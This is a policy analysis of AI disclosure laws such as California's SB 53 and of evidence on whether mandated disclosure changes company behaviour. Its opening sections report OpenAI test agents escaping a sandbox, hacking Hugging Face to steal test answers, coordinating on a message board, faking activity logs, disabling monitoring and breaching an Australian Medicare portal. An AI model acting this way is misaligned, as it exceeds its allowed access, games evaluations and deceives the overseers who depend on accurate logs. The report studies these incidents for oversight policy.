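Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had put the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave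 notes for each other, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition. Three require actual harm: an injury caused by someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights, an injury caused by the developer losing control of a model, or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. So if a foreign government stole OpenAI's best model and nobody was injured, the theft would not be reportable.

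A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the attack may have met the conditions on deception and testing, but doubt that it met the condition on catastrophic risk, since it injured nobody and cost little. An official from Cal OES told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

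The definition requires a developer to judge how dangerous an incident was before it has to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena object that the purpose of a report is to help officials make that judgement. Even if the incident had been reportable, officials would not have learned how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether it had seen warning signs. The state's form covers only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

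State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he is probably right, because its definition included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and did not require an injury. The incident would still have had to increase the risk of catastrophic harm, so OpenAI could have made some of the same arguments.

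California eventually acted, but mostly with older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the state wants a court to change how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue.

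OpenAI responded that every major lab faces the same problem, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. Bonta's complaint draws on some of OpenAI's publications, including its autumn report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A developer could conclude from this that disclosure is risky, much as developers worry that naming a source of training data will help copyright owners sue. But Bonta also complained that OpenAI had given too little detail about dozens of other incidents, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026), so saying little didn't protect the company either.

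### Models below the threshold

SB 53 doesn't cover models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the year's Claude models below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports for those models, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply to them.

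The immediate loss is small, because Anthropic publishes system cards voluntarily. But a computing threshold becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year, and that better methods cut this to a third by next year. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model with about 7 × 10²⁵ operations and would not have to report it.

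Outsiders also can't tell which models are covered. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing used to build Claude models had typically been too high. When a report is missing, outsiders therefore can't tell whether one was required, and missing audits under New York City's hiring law present the same problem.

SB 53's whistleblower rules cover more models than the rest of the law. They apply to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, whatever its size, so a safety researcher could warn the attorney general about a dangerous model even if the law doesn't require a public report on it.

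Legislators could lower the compute threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models based on their capabilities. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations.

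A threshold based on abilities would better reflect how dangerous a model is, but a developer would have to test the model before knowing whether the law applied to it. It might be simpler to cover every general-purpose model from any company that spends enough on AI. Those companies would then have to report on some harmless models, though the reports could be short.

### Late reports

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

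SB 53 would not have helped Australia much. The breach probably wasn't reportable without a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk, and any report would have gone confidentially to an office in California. The law doesn't require a developer to warn an organisation when the developer's model has attacked it.

The deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, which gives a careless developer more time than an attentive one. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. A law could instead set the deadline from the day a developer should have noticed the incident, but officials would need access to the developer's logs to determine that date.

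The EU's code deals with these cases better on paper. A signatory must make an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone was hurt. But the AI Office still had to ask for information. Euronews reported in October 2026 that the office had sent developers questions about incidents involving agents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. According to Uuk, the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response.

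Faster reporting can interfere with stopping an attack, since the same engineers may have to do both. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full report once the problem is under control. They would allow more time for reporting events like the Hugging Face attack, which didn't need an emergency response from the state. They would also make developers report regularly on their unreleased models, so that officials would not depend on somebody recognising an incident.

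### What developers don't know about their own models

A developer can disclose only what it has found out. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticised the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it well enough to govern it. They pointed out that a system may change after someone has inspected it, and that its effects depend on the people and institutions around it as well as its code. They wanted investigators to study those people and institutions along with the algorithm.

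They were writing about older algorithms, but their argument applies even more strongly to today's models. OpenAI had the weights, code, instructions and logs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, as complete a view as any regulator could have demanded. It still learned of the attack from Hugging Face, according to the attorney general's complaint. Reading the weights would not have revealed that hundreds of agents would find a message board and coordinate through it, because that depended on the test, the flaw in the sandbox, and the other agents.

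This is a reason to prefer disclosures about behaviour, such as test results and incidents, to disclosures about code. SB 53 mostly requires disclosures about behaviour. But developers lack good tests for some of the abilities that matter most, as OpenAI admitted about long-range autonomy. The law also requires developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use. A company that makes fewer assessments has less to send, and the law sets no minimum standard for these assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind can reward companies for not looking for risks.

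### Assessors inside the companies

Some developers have started letting outsiders look for what their own staff might miss or leave out. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

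An assessor with this kind of access can ask follow-up questions and compare a company's statements with its records. This lets the assessor check the accuracy of much of what the company says, which most readers of a published summary cannot do. The main limitation is that the company chooses the assessors and decides what they may examine.

OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and their report gave the public its best account of what the agents did. But it covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. These limits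 on scope probably hid more than any redaction could have, because nobody wrote about the excluded questions.

A law could set the scope instead. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The requirement would have started later so that the small pool of AI auditors had time to grow. The final law only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, so a company that seldom uses them could comply by saying so.

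### Details that could help an attacker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for true information that could cause harm or help someone else cause it. Safety reports can contain a lot of this. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon might serve as instructions, and a list of what a safety filter misses would show attackers what to try. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, so publishing the details before anyone had fixed it would have exposed every other organisation with the same software to attack.

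SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect cybersecurity, public safety, national security or trade secrets. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than letting them remove information without saying so, since an investigator at least knows what to request. But the law doesn't require anyone to check the redactions routinely, and a company could use the exemption to hide an embarrassing result.

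Keeping a danger secret can also cause harm, because other companies can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about. Arnold and Llerena therefore want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. They add that outside experts were invaluable in working out what the Hugging Face attack meant, and that most of these experts do not work for governments.

Disclosure to a regulator alone avoids much of the hazard, but the public then has to trust the regulator. A June 2026 US executive order, for example, called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders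 can't tell whether the tests are rigorous or whether officials treat companies equally. If a model passes, its developer may benefit from official approval without the public knowing what the approval was based on.

California's confidential reports have a milder form of the same problem. Cal OES must restrict the summaries of internal risk to staff who need to know. Officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena argue that such information is worth much less if it stays in a state agency with little authority to act, because national security is mainly a federal responsibility. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what was tested, who tested it and whether the model passed, while keeping the methods and detailed results confidential.

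### Risks that a company honestly describes

Even a complete, prompt and accurate disclosure doesn't stop a company from taking a risk. If a developer published a framework saying it would release a model with a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, and then released that model, it would have complied with SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires a developer to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it, and follow it.

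This gives companies some reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, has warned that many leading developers are quietly weakening their commitments, according to KQED. Under SB 53, a company that does this has to publish the change and justify it, but the law sets no standard for the justification.

A safety framework can still constrain the developer that wrote it. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said its forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. OpenAI released the model in early September. It might have paused without SB 53, but the law would have made it riskier to ignore a threshold it had published.

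Binding rules would limit the risk directly. SB 1047 would have required a way to shut a model down completely, safety measures before training began, and annual independent audits. A first violation could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, that is $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. Critics said a shutdown switch was technically infeasible and would have hampered open models, since a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

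In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objected that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

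Their disagreement suggests that disclosure would still be needed under binding limits. To enforce a limit on a model's abilities or computing power, someone outside the company has to know how capable the model is or how much computing power it uses, and at present those figures come from the developers. A limit would also make it more tempting to report false figures, because a company that exceeded it would have to stop.

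### The case for starting with disclosure

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design their own safety practices but have to disclose the evidence, and outsiders would have ways to check it. Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow these recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

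The argument for disclosure begins with how little governments know about frontier AI. If they regulate too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for clear evidence, they may act too late. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen others (2026), calls this an "evidence dilemma". Most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, so a legislature that tried to write detailed safety standards would probably get some of them wrong. Disclosure costs relatively little and produces information that can later justify stricter rules or show that they aren't needed. The 2025 report cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because cigarette companies knew about the dangers of smoking long before the public did.

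Recent events support part of this argument. When Newsom was deciding on SB 1047, eight members of Congress from California wrote to him that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". That claim is much harder to make now that a company has described hundreds of its agents attacking another business. The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

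But the disclosure that changed the debate came voluntarily from OpenAI and Hugging Face. SB 53 had not required it. Starting with disclosure also takes time. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have advanced the state's AI policy by about two years, and models became far more capable in that period.

SB 53 also relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. The experts had recommended third-party assessment, but the legislature removed the mandatory audits. The experts also warned against using computing power alone to decide which models to cover, yet the law exempts any model trained with under 10²⁶ operations, however capable it is. Ziosi et al. acknowledge that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, but they consider SB 53 a critical first step. Several people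 involved in their report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or Cal OES, so they know the subject well but are not detached from it.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report that combines and anonymises the critical safety incidents it has reviewed (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). Developers publicly described many incidents in 2026. If the first report includes few or none of them, legislators will have good evidence that the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow.

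## Whether disclosure changes what companies do

An incident report or a training-data summary makes AI safer only if somebody uses it and the developer then changes something. Researchers have looked at whether companies disclose more, whether they behave better, and whether people come to less harm. One of these effects doesn't guarantee the next, since a company can publish a long, honest report and change nothing. Most studies of AI companies have measured only how much they disclose, so much of the evidence about behaviour and harm comes from older fields such as food and drinking water.

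### Two views of mandated disclosure

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), the policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 policies that made organisations publish facts for a particular purpose, such as preventing food poisoning. For these policies to work, they argue, people must come across the information while making a decision, understand it, and choose differently because of it. The organisation must then notice the change, work out the reason, and respond by reducing the harm. For example, a car buyer who sees a poor safety rating in the showroom can pick another model, and a manufacturer that loses enough sales has a reason to redesign the car. Neither would happen if the rating sat in a government archive. Shen and colleagues note that Fung, Graham and Weil also found that disclosure frequently failed or backfired because the information was poor or companies found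 loopholes.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that legislators keep choosing disclosure because it looks cheap and few people object to it, although it rarely works. Most people don't read what companies must tell them, many who do can't interpret it, and few want to become experts before making a decision. Shortening the forms makes them easier to read but leaves out things that matter. Each new form also leaves people less attention for the rest. US home loans come with 50 disclosure forms, according to Shen and colleagues, and these have not curbed predatory lending. Ben-Shahar and Schneider therefore don't expect better-designed forms to help much.

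Their case is strongest against disclosures that require ordinary people to study an unfamiliar subject, as a summary of training data would for most chatbot users. It is weaker when one journalist or large customer can use the information on behalf of thousands of others. It also seems weaker when the disclosure is a single letter grade in a restaurant window, which is why both sides of the debate have paid so much attention to Los Angeles's restaurant grades.

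### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display in their windows a card with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall in admissions, so restaurants seem to have become cleaner too.

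If this result was right, a simple disclosure had improved companies' behaviour and reduced harm. *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* reports that the result influenced many policy reforms and persuaded even sceptics that simple disclosure works.

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with better data, which did not support the 20% fall. An earlier version of their paper explains that they extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009, and added illnesses that doctors must report to the authorities and salmonella cases going back to 1964.

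The main reason was that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began. Suppose a county normally has 1,000 admissions for food poisoning a year, and an outbreak raises the number to 1,250. When the outbreak ends, admissions fall by 20%, whatever the county has done about its restaurants. A comparison with Northern California, which had no such outbreak, would make it look as if the grades caused the fall.

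Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They found that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen markedly compared with central and Northern California, but conceded that the difference was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) questioned this explanation in a response, asking in its title whether grading in one county had immediately cut illness by 20% across the whole region.

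Ho and colleagues have the better argument about illness. Neighbouring counties are the fairest comparison because they went through the same outbreak, and that comparison shows no clear benefit from the grades. A small effect could still have gone undetected.

The rise in inspection scores is also hard to interpret. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group, reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. It also cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Inspectors may hesitate to give a restaurant a B if they know it could drive away customers. AI developers that test their own models and publish the results have an even stronger reason to be lenient.

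Some later evidence favours grading. Food Safety Magazine describes a study of outbreaks between 2016 and 2018. Areas that posted graded inspection results at restaurants tended to have fewer outbreaks, and those that used letter grades had the fewest. But health departments that choose to post grades may also inspect more thoroughly, so the study can't show that the grades reduced outbreaks.

### Food labels and drinking water

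US nutrition labels are the model for much of AI disclosure, but the Food and Drug Administration has rarely enforced the rules on them. Shen and colleagues report that it secured only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Under federal law, competitors but not consumers can sue over a misleading label. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice while another federal agency was investigating POM's own claims that its juice prevented disease.

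Competitors could be useful critics of AI disclosures because they have expertise that most regulators lack. But a developer that accused a rival of publishing a misleading training-data summary would invite questions about its own.

Food labels have also changed products for the worse. Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers to declare sesame as an allergen. A bakery that uses sesame in some products has to clean its equipment carefully to keep traces out of the others. Some companies found it easier to add a little sesame to the other products and declare it. Their labels were accurate, but people with sesame allergies had fewer foods they could safely eat. A developer could respond similarly to a disclosure law, by declaring that its data may include personal information instead of removing that information.

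The evidence from drinking water is more encouraging. Since the late 1990s, US water suppliers have had to give customers an annual report on the contaminants in their water and any legal limits they have broken. Large suppliers must mail it to every customer, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts. They estimated that requiring larger suppliers to mail the reports cut their violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

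The drop in violations is good evidence that water suppliers improved their practices, though the researchers did not count illnesses. It is also surprising, because households that dislike their water report usually can't switch suppliers. Customers may have complained to local officials, or managers may have hated the idea of mailing bad news to every home. The reports compared each supplier with fixed legal limits, so readers could recognize a problem without any expertise.

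### Scoring AI developers

Researchers at Stanford and other US universities have tracked AI developers' openness since October 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. ("Foundation model" means much the same as "general-purpose AI model".) They score each company's main model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company states how much energy it used for training or published a risk evaluation when it released the model. The index measures only disclosure, so a company can earn a point for describing a weak safeguard.

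For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched for public information about ten companies, which scored an average of 37 out of 100. Six months later, they asked companies to report on each indicator themselves (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*). Fourteen of the 19 companies they contacted agreed, and the average score rose to 58. Each developer disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that it had not previously made public.

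Companies had evidently been keeping quiet about many things that they were willing to disclose when asked. All eight developers in both editions improved, though OpenAI gained only one point and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gained 50. Some of the new information was easy to give. Several companies, for instance, clarified that they didn't use human labour to create training data.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that companies seldom explain why they change, so it is hard to know how much of the change an index caused. They cite a study of an older index that ranked 26 technology companies on privacy and free expression. The study, based on interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced the companies.

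In December 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score had fallen to 41. The table gives scores for the 13 companies in that edition. Earlier averages include some companies that the researchers no longer score.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
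| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | | | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | | | 26 |
| Mistral | | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | | | 14 |
| xAI | | | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Most of the 17-point fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The five that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63 points, while the four newcomers averaged less than 22. The nine companies in both editions fell by only six points on average, from 55 to 49. Of those nine, IBM and Writer improved a great deal, while the other seven lost an average of nearly 15 points.

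Harder indicators explain some of the remaining fall, but it is impossible to say how much. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers adapted 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do. In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained the model to have.

Two other changes lowered the scores. Anthropic and Mistral stopped preparing their own reports, so the researchers had to search for the information as they had in 2023. Mistral also switched its main model from one whose weights anyone could download to one whose weights it kept private.

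Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing supplier, but neither did so in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies its researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Of those that declined, one said it was too busy and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

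A low score on the index can embarrass a company but doesn't carry a fine. The risk of embarrassment seems to have been enough to get many companies to disclose information in 2024, but not in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies still want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

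IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. But IBM said its model cost only about $10 million, so it had fewer expensive secrets to protect than the largest developers. Its answers also closely followed the format of the researchers' examples. The Stanford centre that runs the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, although Wan and colleagues say these did not affect the scores.

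### What developers publish about their models' effects

Evidence that a model is causing harm mostly appears after its release. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, reviews what developers publish at that stage. It draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It covers 13 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and divides their work into 19 activities (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

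The leading developers made significant progress between 2025 and 2026 in publishing how people use their models. They made moderate progress on research into social effects, reports of incidents and policy violations, and user feedback. The rest of the field made only limited progress on incidents. The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur.

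Developers report how much child abuse material they find, but not how often people misuse their models in other ways. This is probably largely because US law requires online services to report the child abuse material they find to a national clearing house. Developers have also published research on the risks to entry-level workers, but not on the risk that the workers who label their data will be abused. They seem more willing to study the effects of their products than their own treatment of workers.

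Like the index, this review measures how much developers disclose. It can't show that developers who publish more about misuse do more to prevent it.

### What happened after Gender Shades

The best evidence that published information has changed AI products comes from a follow-up to *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit of programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The first audit tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested them with the same photographs in August 2018 and added programs from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos.

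| Program | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |

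The companies acted quickly. The auditors sent them the results privately in December 2017, and the *New York Times* covered the study in February 2018. IBM released a new version first, after 66 days, and the other two followed within about six months.

The audit probably caused much of this improvement. The programs improved most for darker-skinned women, the group for whom the audit had found the highest error rates. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. Amazon and Kairos, which had not faced the same publicity, still had error rates for darker-skinned women similar to the audited companies' original rates.

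The comparison has some weaknesses. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. The companies in the first audit could have tuned their programs to this test. The auditors had not given them the photographs, but the published study gave enough detail to recreate the set. Buolamwini worked on both audits, so the follow-up was not independent of the first.

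Fixing one task did not fix face recognition in general. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

The response to the audit also created a new problem with consent. To make its programs fairer, IBM put together a more diverse set of face photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr. This made its data more representative, but the people in the photographs had not agreed to this use of their faces, and responsible data use also requires consent.

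An audit can reveal things that a company's own disclosure might not. IBM repeated the test itself and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. A customer who read IBM's figure without knowing about the threshold would have thought the error rate for these women was about a fifth of what the auditors found.

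The auditors also chose to test several competing products at once and to name the companies. Once one company fixed its product, the others would look worse by comparison. Neither an anonymous audit nor a company's report on only its own product would have created this pressure.

Raji and Buolamwini measured improvements in practice but not changes in harm, because they did not count how many people the programs had misclassified in real use or record what happened to them. A more accurate program could even do more harm, depending on who uses it, for instance by helping the police to track protesters. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or paused sales of face recognition to the police in June 2020. The immediate cause was the widespread protests for racial equality, though the audit had helped to make the technology controversial.

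### Conditions for an effect

*Gender Shades* gave readers one number per product, from the same test. Information about frontier models is rarely so easy to compare. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had published tests of their models' abilities, but only two had released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None had adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Only four had tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time. The EU's template for training data gives developers a common format, but that doesn't make lists of broad categories easier to compare.

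Somebody also has to be able to interpret the information. Few restaurant customers could have discovered what was wrong with the evidence from Los Angeles, but Ho and colleagues could because they had the underlying records. Ho's earlier paper, *Fudging the nudge*, argued for publishing detailed inspection data so that intermediaries could check how well food safety programmes work and explain the results to consumers. Outsiders can do the same for AI products they can test themselves. But as *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) points out, only developers can give an authoritative account of where their data came from or how much a model cost.

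Ordinary users may do little with a disclosure even when it is clear and they believe it. In an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), about 1,600 Americans read a persuasive message about public policy that an AI model had written. Some saw a label saying that AI had written it. Nearly all participants who saw a label believed it, but the label had no significant effect on how much the message changed their minds. The experiment tested a label on a model's output, so it doesn't show how people would react to a safety report, which takes much longer to read.

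People who want to act on a disclosure usually need an alternative. Shen and colleagues point out that there may be no cleaner model to switch to if every developer trains on as much of the internet as it can get. Even a fully informed user might then have to choose between using such a model and going without.

Businesses that buy AI are in a stronger position to demand disclosure because they can make it a condition of a contract. They also have a reason to demand it, since they may be liable for what a model does in their products. The four companies in the 2025 index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged about 30. Wan and colleagues think business customers' demands may explain this. Four companies are too few to be sure, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. But *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*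 found in interviews that developers often give disclosure low priority unless it helps people adopt their products or the law requires it.

The threat of penalties can push companies to improve even when their customers have few alternatives. Water suppliers improved although few customers could leave, and they could expect a regulator to act if they kept breaking the limits. In AI, far more developers published EU training-data summaries once fines were close. Employers in New York could decide for themselves whether the hiring law covered them, and few published an audit. But a penalty for publishing nothing mainly gets companies to publish something. To make the documents informative, regulators would also have to penalise vague answers.

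### Whether disclosure reduces harm from frontier AI

These studies measured how much frontier developers published. None compared the harm done by more and less transparent developers, so none shows that disclosure has reduced harm.

Broad trends can't show whether disclosure changes what companies do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that documented AI incidents are increasing and that developers became less transparent in 2025. But many more people were also using AI, and more capable systems were available, so these trends don't establish that secrecy caused the incidents. Better disclosure could also raise the number of recorded incidents, since some that companies now keep to themselves would become public.

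The dispute over restaurant grades shows how much these studies depend on a fair comparison. Researchers could compare Los Angeles with neighbouring counties that had been through the same outbreak. AI developers mostly release the same models everywhere, so if a California disclosure law makes a model safer, people in Texas benefit too, leaving no unaffected group to compare with. Researchers could instead compare models just above and just below the computing threshold in California's SB 53, much as Bennear and Olmstead used the rule that only large water suppliers had to mail their reports. But there are only a few frontier developers, and a company that improves its safeguards for one model will probably use them for others.

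Catastrophes are harder still to study, because even a very dangerous industry might go years without one. Researchers would have to use measures that don't depend on a catastrophe, such as how long developers take to fix a reported flaw or how often their safeguards fail in an independent test. They would need these figures from before and after a disclosure law takes effect, and developers don't yet publish most of them.
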